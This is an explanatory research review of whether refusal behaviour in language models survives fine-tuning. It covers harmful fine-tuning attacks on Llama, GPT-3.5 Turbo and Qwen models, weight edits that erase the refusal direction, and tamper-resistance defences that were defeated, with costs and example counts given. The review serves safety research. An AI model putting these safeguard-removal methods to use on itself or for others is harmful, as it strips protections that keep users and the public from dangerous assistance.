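# How Durable Are the Links Between Safety Behavior and Capability When AI Models Are Fine-Tuned?

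## What it means for safety and capability to be linked, and how later training tests the link

A safety-capability coupling is a link between how safely an AI model behaves and how capable it is, such that changing one tends to change the other. Developers release large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, with both traits, so the same model writes working software and declines to explain how to make a nerve agent. The two traits may depend on each other, or they may just be present in the same model. Further training can test this, because the stronger the link, the more capability a model loses when someone trains away its safe behavior. If the link is weak, that person gets a model that is just as capable but lacks the safeguards.

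### The stages of training

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts these numbers until the predictions improve. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on an immense body of text, from which it learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much else. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is called a base model, and despite all it has learned, it is as likely to continue a question as to answer it.

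Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and reward outputs that people prefer. Most of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from this stage.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology records. Fine-tuning changes the same weights as post-training, and in much the same way, so someone else can in principle overwrite anything a developer trained into the model at that stage.

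Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which takes less. The method freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product the network adds to W. A square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers. An adapter of rank 2, in which the shorter side of A and B is two numbers long, holds about 49,000, and Hu and colleagues found that ranks as low as one or two could suffice. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000, and the adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model.

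An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps its weights private may still sell fine-tuning as a service, but it can inspect the customer's data and refuse the job. It loses this control if it releases the weights. Bengio and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall weights after release, and that users can remove safeguards from open models more easily than from closed ones.

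### Two sources of a link

Safety and capability can be coupled through a shared mechanism, meaning that both depend on the same internal machinery. To refuse a request for a poison, a model first has to understand the request, and it does so with the same grasp of language and chemistry that it uses to help a student. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) look for the parameters behind safe behavior, building on the point that handling a harmful query takes general ability as well as safety awareness. The dependence may run only one way, though, because a model that has stopped refusing may still understand requests as well as ever.

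The other source is co-occurrence, where a model has both traits only because a developer trained both into it. The traits need not depend on any shared part of the network. A crude change can still damage both, as random noise added to all the weights presumably would with refusals and arithmetic, but a change aimed at one trait can leave the other intact.

Geneticists make the same distinction. Two traits may be passed down together because one gene affects both, or because two genes lie close together on a chromosome. In the second case, the genes can separate in later generations.

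Comparing released models can't distinguish the two sources, because companies that train capable models mostly train them to refuse as well, so the traits would appear together either way. Researchers have to intervene instead, changing a model's safety behavior and measuring the effect on its capability. Some developers have also tried to create a link deliberately. Of fifteen recent defenses against malicious fine-tuning, *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) counts three whose main aim is self-destruction, meaning that training the model to give harmful answers is meant to ruin its general competence.

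### A linear example

Suppose we treat a model's weights as one long vector. Safety is the vector's projection on a unit vector a, capability is its projection on a unit vector b, and the angle between a and b is t. How far must the weights move to lower safety by 1 without changing capability?

If d is the change, lowering safety by 1 means a·d = −1, and holding capability fixed means b·d = 0, so d must be perpendicular to b. Safety then depends only on how far d moves along the part of a perpendicular to b, which is a − (cos t)b and has length sin t. Moving one unit directly against that part lowers safety by sin t, so lowering safety by 1 takes a movement of length 1/sin t.

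Someone who doesn't care about capability can take the shortest route, which is straight against a. This route always has length 1 and reduces capability by cos t.

| Angle between a and b | Distance needed with capability held fixed | Capability lost on the shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.0 | 0 |
| 60° | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 2.0 | 0.87 |
| 10° | 5.8 | 0.98 |
| 1° | 57.3 | almost 1 |
| 0° | no solution | 1 |

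Separating safety from capability is impossible only when the angle between them is zero. As the angle shrinks toward zero, the distance required to separate them grows slowly at first and then steeply. An attacker can shorten that distance by accepting some loss of capability. At 10 degrees, for example, accepting a loss of 0.5 cuts it from 5.8 to about 3.0. Links between safety and capability therefore vary in strength, so asking only whether the two are linked is usually the wrong question.

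If safety and capability merely co-occur, the angle between a and b is 90 degrees. The developer has moved the weights a long way along both directions, so both readings are high, but moving along one direction doesn't change the other reading. Chance would also produce this angle, because two random directions in a space of billions of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. A small angle would need an explanation, and the obvious one is that safety and capability share mechanisms.

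The example is misleading if taken literally, partly because real networks are not linear and the slope changes as the weights move. Zloczower and colleagues describe a defended model that starts on a nearly flat stretch, where the first steps of harmful training achieve little, but later steps reach a steep descent. They offer this only as one possible mechanism, but it shows why the first hundred steps of an attack may be a poor guide to the next thousand.

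It's also doubtful that safety has its own direction in a model's weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of five small open models from the Llama and Qwen families before and after alignment training, and extracted the strongest directions in the difference. These directions weren't specific to safety. A fine-tuning update restricted to them had more effect than an equally large update along random directions, both when training on math problems raised accuracy and when training on harmful answers raised harmfulness. When the researchers fine-tuned on math problems mixed with 20 percent harmful examples and then deleted the strongest directions from the result, harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Any training seems to have a large effect along these directions. That is an obstacle for defenses that try to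 filter out harm by projection, and Li and colleagues add that the supposed safety regions shift with the dataset used to find them. But a training run can still find a change that removes safety or capability and spares the other, even if nobody can identify the two directions, so these results don't show that the two are hard to separate.

### Three meanings of "superficial"

When researchers call safety training superficial, as they often do, they can mean that it affects only the first words of an answer, that it sits in a few weights or internal directions, or that a little further training can reverse it. People easily confuse these claims, but only the third concerns durability, which is the amount of further training a behavior withstands, measured in examples, steps or computing power.

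The claim about first words has good evidence. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, and 96.1 percent of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then forced the base version, which had no safety training, to open its answers with a refusal phrase. The most effective phrase cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6 percent to 2.1 percent. Safety training could therefore achieve much of its visible effect just by making a model more likely to open with a refusal phrase.

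The same researchers tried to extend the model's safety behavior beyond the start of its answers. They fine-tuned the chat model on 256 constructed examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to keep it useful. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully 42.1 percent of the time and the retrained model 2.8 percent. But fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undermine the retrained model's safety, though in several cases the damage was smaller than in the original.

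*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traces refusal to one direction in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it reads and writes. Erasing that direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates this account, reporting distinct directions for different types of refusal, with a shared core. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) examines the model's weights and describes a sparse set of safety-critical regions that researchers could remove with little loss of usefulness.

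Freezing those regions during later fine-tuning preserved the refusals only against minor modifications, perhaps because the training created new pathways around the frozen regions. Knowing where a behavior is currently located in a model therefore doesn't tell us how hard it would be to remove.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines a safeguard as durable if nobody can remove it by modifying the weights, or if doing so is significantly harder than usual. The paper compares this to the rating of safes. A TL-15 safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover longer attacks. A claim about a model's durability likewise needs to specify the attacker's tools and time. *TamperTest*, a testing framework from 2026, therefore tracks a model's behavior throughout the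 fine-tuning run, whereas older evaluations compare only the start and the end.

There is also more than one way to measure how much it takes to adapt a model. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining and that later training mainly selects a format for its answers. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that the hypothesis lacks a precise definition. Its supporters point to adaptation with few examples, few changed parameters, or only a prompt, as though these were separate kinds of evidence. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure all three by the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task, given access to the model's weights. A small dataset, an adapter and a prompt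 each count as part of such a program, so one can compare their sizes in bits. Programs as short as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. The researchers set no length below which an adaptation counts as superficial, because they see no principled cutoff, and instead study the trade-off between length and performance.

The tasks were math, translation and instruction following, not safety, so the kilobyte figures don't apply directly to refusals. The measure also ignores the work of finding the program, which matters for durability. A short change to a model may still take a great deal of computing power to discover.

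### Why successes and failures count differently

The durability of a link is the least effort needed to break it. Nobody can measure this minimum directly, because that would require trying every possible modification. A successful attempt gives an upper bound. If an afternoon of fine-tuning removes a model's refusals without changing its benchmark scores, breaking the link takes an afternoon at most. A failed attempt gives no lower bound, because it tests only one dataset, learning rate and number of steps. The same is true of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues study. No procedure can compute the shortest one, but every program they find gives an upper bound on its length.

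RepNoise is a defense that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful content toward random noise. Its developers reported that the protected model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with the released model and the original code and settings. Their only change was to shuffle the training data, and they ran the attack five times with different random seeds. Trying different seeds was enough to make the defense fail. It was also enough to defeat TAR, a defense whose developers had tested it against 28 variants of attack and claimed it could resist up to 5,000 training steps.

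Attackers also have the advantage of time. A defender commits to one version of the model before release, and whoever downloads it can study it and then decide how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues isolated this advantage by running one fixed attack for three passes through 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They tested it against six defenses on four models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a 0-to-1 rating of how fully and usefully a model answers harmful requests. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. One defense did better than the others, keeping harmfulness low throughout on one of the models, but this shows resistance only to three passes of this particular attack.

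Successful attacks also need to be checked for lost capability. An attack that makes a model willing to comply with harmful requests but leaves it incoherent hasn't separated safety from capability, and in several of the 72 runs harmfulness rose only as general capability fell. Any claim that the two separate easily therefore depends on capability benchmarks, which may miss abilities that nobody thought to test. A ceiling also applies only to the model it was measured on, and the attacks on these defenses used models of seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

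## Refusals in chat models: removed with little loss of capability

Refusals are the simplest safety behavior to test for a link with capability, because researchers can count them and run capability benchmarks before and after changing a model. Three teams published tests of this kind in October 2023. Each trained most of the refusals out of a chat model and found it nearly as capable as before.

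### The demonstrations of 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 new harmful instructions, spread over 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5, a score that required the model to carry out the instruction in full. This is stricter than counting missing refusals, because a vague or incompetent answer doesn't count.

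Fine-tuning on ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 percent to 88.8 percent and cost less than $0.20. For the Llama model, ten examples took only five weight updates and raised the rate from 0.3 percent to 50 percent. With 100 examples, the rate reached 91.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80 percent for Llama.

The team tested general capability only on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge rates conversational answers from 1 to 10, the version trained on 100 harmful examples scored 7.46, down from 8.00. Another result in the same paper suggests that the loss of refusals didn't cause this drop. Training on Alpaca, a common set of ordinary instructions, removed less of the safety behavior, raising the harmfulness rate only to 31.8 percent, but it lowered the MT-Bench score further, to 6.68. On seven legal tasks, the model trained on harmful examples did worse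 on the four that required a one-word choice and better on the three that required free text.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, covered more models. They fine-tuned eight chat models from five organizations, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on 100 question-and-answer pairs, which took no more than an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). They then tested the models on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, which they had excluded from the training data. The original models gave prohibited answers to between 0 and 25.5 percent of the questions, and the modified models to between 98 and 99.5 percent. Meta had used about 100,000 safety examples to train Llama-2-13B-Chat, but fine-tuning on 50 harmful examples raised its violation rate from zero to 93 percent. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, all in English, the model also gave prohibited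 answers to 98.5 percent of the questions in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French.

Across six capability benchmarks, the models' average scores changed by between -1.0 and +2.6 points. Scores on individual benchmarks changed more. Baichuan 2-7B, for example, gained 7.9 points on a reasoning test and lost 6.3 on a test of physical common sense. On most benchmarks, some models improved and others got worse, which looks more like noise than damage to something the models need. Grade-school math is a partial exception, because most of the models lost a little, up to 3.0 points. Ordinary forgetting could explain this, since the training data contained no math.

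In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model, the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it, to stop refusing harmful requests. They trained a low-rank adapter on one GPU with a budget of less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the modified model refused 5. Accuracy rose from 62 to 63 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 82 to 83 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Lermen and colleagues kept the dataset and exact method private to make misuse harder.

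| Source | Model | Harmful examples | Cost | Safety, before and after | Capability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | Harmfulness rate 1.8% → 88.8% | Not tested |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | Not given | Harmfulness rate 1.8% → 91.8% | MT-Bench 8.00 → 7.46 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 | Up to 1 GPU-hour | Violation rate 0% → 99.5% | Six-benchmark average 55.8 → 55.1 |
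| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Dataset withheld | Under $200 | Refusal rate 95% → 0.6% | MMLU 62% → 63% |

Removing safety training soon became even cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) put the computing cost at less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version. It also reported that the computing time needed fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024.

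These results show that removing refusals from particular models takes at most a little effort and causes at most a small loss of capability. They are a poor basis for comparing models, because each team chose its own data, training settings and tests. Nearly three years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still found little infrastructure for testing modified models. It identified only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which anyone had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

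### A systematic search

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, built a common test and ran it on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Sixteen were ordinary base or post-trained models, and five were versions of one Llama model with added defenses. The researchers applied nine kinds of modification to each:

- Six involved training on harmful examples. Two of these were plain fine-tuning, of all the weights or of an adapter. One used examples in French, and three combined harmful answers with wording borrowed from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.
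- Two involved training on harmless book text, to represent accidental damage.
- One left the weights alone and altered the internal representation of the prompt while the model was running.

Hossain and colleagues trained each model 40 times with each of the eight training methods, using an automated search to choose the settings. They measured every resulting model's StrongREJECT score and its accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question. They discarded any run that lost more than 10 percent of the original model's accuracy, then chose the remaining run with the highest StrongREJECT score. Searching for settings would have taken too much computation for the method that doesn't change the weights, so they ran it with fixed settings.

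Forty failed attempts to remove refusals, each with different settings, would be better evidence of durability than one, though still only for the methods on the list. But none of the 21 models resisted every modification. Each scored above 0.74 under at least one, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The choice of harmful training method made only a modest difference, with average scores across the models ranging from 0.76 to 0.84. Even fine-tuning on the harmless book text weakened refusals.

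The 0.74 is the score after modification, and the increase from the starting score varied. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any modification, so it had few refusals to remove. Scores also depend on which model judges the responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across the malicious modifications when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 0.76 when a smaller specialized model was, so a difference of a few hundredths between papers' scores means little.

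### Why the capability limit matters

A StrongREJECT score measures whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was, but not whether the answer was correct. A model that has lost most of its knowledge can still score high by writing detailed, confident answers that are wrong.

To show what happens without the limit, Hossain and colleagues picked the run with the highest StrongREJECT score, regardless of its effect on capability. When they fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B, the model from the selected run had an MMLU-Pro accuracy of 18 percent, down from 59 percent before fine-tuning. Guessing gives about 10 percent. Such a model would be of little use to anyone planning serious harm. The limit would have excluded any run that left accuracy below about 53 percent.

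Qwen3-8B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.89 within the limit, under one of the methods that borrow from jailbreaks. Its collapse to 18 percent in the unrestricted search is therefore not good evidence that refusals and knowledge are tightly coupled in this model. The unrestricted search was like the attacker in the linear example who takes the shortest route, while the limit led the search to a less damaging one.

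The limit allows losses of up to a tenth, so TamperBench shows that an attacker can remove refusals with little loss of capability, but not that they can do so with no loss. The limit also relies on a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro. In a check on six models, when MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by 10 percent or more, scores for instruction following, conversation, math and coding each fell by as much in 79 to 89 percent of cases. But scores on a test of practical biology research skills were unrelated to MMLU-Pro accuracy, so a modification could destroy abilities that matter for misuse without exceeding the limit.

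The same check compared changes in harmfulness with changes in MMLU-Pro accuracy over 48 combinations of model and method. The rank correlation was −0.39, meaning that harmfulness tended to rise more where accuracy fell more. Hossain and colleagues describe the two as largely independent. The correlation is too large to ignore, but it need not reflect a link between them, because heavier training would raise harmfulness and lower accuracy even if the two were not linked.

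### Larger models, and what post-training leaves behind

Hossain and colleagues also ran smaller searches on two larger models. After harmful fine-tuning with an adapter, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Of these two larger models, the team tried a jailbreak-based method only on Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.88, compared with 0.89 for Qwen3-8B. The evidence is thin, with one larger model per family and at most two methods, but these results don't suggest that refusals are harder to remove from larger models.

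Another way to test durability is to compare base models with their post-trained versions after applying the same modification to both. If the refusals that post-training adds were durable, the post-trained versions should remain safer.

In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained models ended up slightly less harmful than the base models. The post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious modifications, compared with 0.84 for its base version, and the other sizes showed similar gaps. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models generally ended up more harmful than the base models. This gap was clearest at 1 billion parameters and very modest at 3 and 8 billion.

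StrongREJECT's component ratings help explain the difference. After modification, the post-trained Qwen3-4B still refused 15 percent of harmful requests, compared with 9 percent for the base model, and its harmful answers were slightly less specific and convincing. At 8 billion parameters, the two Qwen versions refused about equally often, and most of the remaining gap came from the quality of the answers. The base and post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models both refused 10 percent of requests, but the post-trained one gave slightly better harmful answers.

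Fine-tuning Llama 3 removed the extra refusals that post-training had added but preserved the instruction-following skill that came from the same post-training, as we would expect if the two traits merely co-occurred. The link may be slightly durable in the smaller Qwen3 models, but six percentage points of extra refusals would do little to stop an attacker.

Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, mainly because the smaller model wrote worse answers. The component ratings show that the two models refused at nearly the same rate, 12 and 10 percent respectively, so the smaller model's lower average doesn't mean that it resists modification better.

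### Two ways of removing refusals from one model

If removing refusals reduces a model's capability, either refusal and capability rely on some of the same mechanisms or the removal method did unrelated damage. Removing refusals from the same model in two different ways can distinguish these explanations. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) did this with three ordinary chat models and three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

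One method was fine-tuning on a mixture of 98 percent harmless book text and 2 percent harmful examples. The other was a direct edit of the weights, without any training, that stops the network from writing along the refusal direction in its activations.

Halloran measured refusals on the StrongREJECT prompts and capability on seven benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Each capability loss below is the average of the relative declines on those seven benchmarks.

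| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after fine-tuning | Refusals after weight edit | Benchmark loss from fine-tuning | Benchmark loss from weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
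| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest case. The weight edit cut its refusals from 98.4 percent to 9.9 percent with no average loss in benchmark results. Fine-tuning cut refusals less, to 24.9 percent, but lowered benchmark results by 20 percent. If the model needed the mechanism behind its refusals for general tasks, the weight edit should have lowered its results at least as much as fine-tuning did. The 20 percent loss must therefore have come from the fine-tuning method, not from a link between refusals and capability.

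The pattern of the losses supports this. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions about its answer, the fine-tuned Llama fell from 79.9 to 30.9, and this drop accounts for more than two-fifths of the average loss. A model trained mainly on continuing passages from books could easily get worse at following instructions, whatever happened to its refusals. Halloran's comparison doesn't include a run on the book text alone, which would have tested this directly. The damage more likely came from Halloran's particular data and settings than from fine-tuning itself, since Yang and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues removed refusals by fine-tuning with almost no loss of capability.

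The seven benchmarks consist of harmless tasks, so they don't measure abilities needed only for harmful requests. Halloran's other tests suggest that the edit did not damage at least one such ability, writing prompts that get another model to misbehave. With Qwen3-4B as the target, the original Llama-3.1-8B succeeded for 59.7 percent of the goals, the fine-tuned version for 59.5 percent, and the edited version for 65.2 percent. The fine-tuned model refused far less than the original but was no better at the task, so a fall in refusals alone is a poor measure of how dangerous a model has become.

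The comparison doesn't rule out that the 9.9 percent of refusals left after the edit are the ones most closely tied to capability. Even if they are, the edit removed the great majority of this model's refusals with no measurable loss of capability on these benchmarks.

### Reasoning models

The reasoning models are a harder test of the inference, because the weight edit worked less well on them. On the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, the edit reduced refusals only from 81.2 to 70.6 percent and lowered benchmark performance by 5.4 percent. Fine-tuning reduced refusals to 34.8 percent and lowered performance by 2.8 percent. This again shows that most of the refusals could be removed without a large loss, although the edit's results alone might suggest that reasoning had tied refusals and capability together. The edit was the worse method on both measures here, the reverse of what happened with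 Llama-3.1-8B. Halloran had made only minimal changes to the edit's code, which was written for ordinary chat models, so it may have fitted this model badly.

The capability loss in the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B is harder to explain away. The model refused only 39.3 percent of harmful requests to begin with. The edit lowered this to 26.5 percent with a 5.5 percent loss of capability, while fine-tuning removed slightly fewer refusals with a 14.9 percent loss. Since both methods reduced capability, a weak coupling remains possible in this model, but removing as many refusals as the edit did requires a loss of at most 5.5 percent.

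General damage seems unlikely, though. The edit lowered the model's score on an easy science test from 78.1 to 69.2 but raised its score for following instructions from 73.5 to 76.5. Halloran also ran the science test without the model's usual chat format, so the drop may not occur in normal use. If a third method removed the refusals without reducing capability, it would show that the two can be separated in this model.

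Newer models don't seem to be consistently more resistant to these methods. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open-weight releases, including recent Qwen and Gemma models, using both edits to the refusal direction and a more general optimization method. Removing refusals had become harder in some pairs and easier in others, and most of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The study also tested a common shortcut for checking side effects, which measures how much an edit changes the model's predictions for the first token of its answer. A small change in those predictions didn't guarantee a small loss of capability, so benchmarks are needed to support a claim that an edit preserved capability.

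## Recognizing harm, refusing and producing harmful answers: three abilities that come apart

When fine-tuning stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests, the model's answers don't reveal which ability it has lost. To refuse, a model has to recognize that the request is harmful, and that recognition has to lead to a refusal. To give a useful answer, it has to be able to write the harmful text. These abilities could depend on general capability to different degrees, so researchers have tried to separate them by measuring and altering the network itself.

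### Early evidence that refusal is simple

The 2024 studies of the refusal direction, safety-critical weights and opening words all suggested that refusal occupies very little of a model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues ran 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and averaged each model's activations over each set. The activations at one layer and token form a vector, and the difference between the two average vectors is a candidate refusal direction. The team tried candidates from every layer on separate prompts and kept the most effective one.

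Let r be this direction, scaled to length 1, and let x be any activation vector. Erasing the direction replaces x with x − (r·x)r, which removes the part of x that lies along r and leaves the rest unchanged. The team did this at every layer. When they instead added the unscaled difference to the activations, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

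Erasing the direction didn't remove every way of refusing. On a benchmark of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2-7B complied with 79.9 percent without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 22.6 percent with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The edited Qwen models complied about equally often with or without a system prompt.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the distinct directions for safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble the directions for refusing requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a jailbreak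 can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues scored each weight in two Llama 2 chat models by its influence on refusals and, separately, by its influence on ordinary answers. Deleting the weights with the highest refusal scores removed the refusals, but it also cut average accuracy on six benchmarks from 0.58 to about 0.35. When the researchers spared the weights that mattered for ordinary answers, deleting less than 3 percent of all weights made nearly every attack succeed, and accuracy stayed above 0.5. Much of what supports refusal therefore also supports other abilities, but an attacker can remove refusals without deleting that part.

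The same study contains an early hint that recognizing harm and refusing are separate abilities. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For more than half of the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95 percent accuracy. But deleting the heads with the most accurate classifiers was a poor way to remove refusals, so many heads carry information about harm without controlling refusal.

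In their 2024 study of token depth, Qi and colleagues also compared how chat models and their base versions predict each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed mostly over the first few tokens. The researchers trace this to the training data and rewards. People who write example answers rarely begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. And once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening during training, so it receives almost no penalty for continuing one.

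This also helps explain why harmful fine-tuning works so fast. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its predictions for the opening tokens changed most, and six weight updates raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. Like Qi and colleagues' retraining, the staged safety training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches further into an answer than standard safety training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, it suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly.

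### Recognition outlasts refusal

If fine-tuning mostly changes how an answer begins, the model might still recognize what is harmful. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* by fine-tuning six chat models on up to 100 harmful examples each. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families. Before fine-tuning, they explicitly refused between 91 and 100 percent of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, none refused more than 6 percent.

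Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained a linear probe on each original model's activations for 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, and here a higher sum indicated a more harmful prompt. They then froze the probe and applied it to the fine-tuned model's activations for the same prompts. If fine-tuning had erased the distinction between harmful and benign prompts, the probe would have failed.

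It mostly didn't. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The frozen probes scored between 0.750 and 0.995 across six models, four network depths and three repetitions. Part of this performance requires no understanding, because a classifier that only counted words reached about 0.84 on the same prompts. The probes beat that classifier in 67 of the 72 tests.

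Safety training contributed little to the distinction, which the models had mostly learned in pretraining. Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three base models that had never had safety training, and these probes scored between 0.907 and 0.944. Probes on the chat versions of the same models scored between 0.946 and 0.976.

Fine-tuning did shift the probe's scores as a whole. Harmful prompts still tended to score higher than benign ones, but the original cutoff for labeling a prompt harmful no longer fell between the two groups. With that cutoff, the probe's accuracy was 60 percent or lower in 49 of the 72 tests. On unseen prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, resetting the cutoff using only benign prompts raised accuracy from 60 to 71 percent. If refusal depends on a similar cutoff inside the model, a shift like this could conceivably stop refusals without erasing the model's recognition of harm,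 but the experiment doesn't test that.

Recognition also persists while a model is writing a harmful answer. Partway through an answer, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the activations at that marker. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to distinguish as they got longer. Activations at the answer's tokens gave a much weaker signal, so how much recognition researchers find depends on which tokens they examine.

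### Why protecting the right layers isn't enough

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. To find where fine-tuning had broken refusal, Lee and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text. At one layer, they overwrote the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's, for the prompt and each token of the answer. The fine-tuned model's remaining layers then completed the computation.

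Overwriting activations at layer 12 of the Llama model brought the refusal rate to at most 5 percent, while doing so at layer 15 brought it to between 77 and 91 percent. Fine-tuning had changed the later layers too, but they could evidently still produce a refusal if they received the right input. Activations copied from a benign prompt never raised the rate above 10 percent, so the recovery wasn't just a side effect of disturbing the network.

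Freezing every layer up to this point as a defense did not stop the attack. When the researchers froze the first 18 layers of the Llama model and repeated the attack on the other 14, refusals again fell to 1 percent or less with 100 harmful examples. The layer at which overwriting restored refusals moved from 15 to 27 or 28. On the other five models, the attack still reduced refusals to 3 percent or less when the layers up to the corresponding point were frozen.

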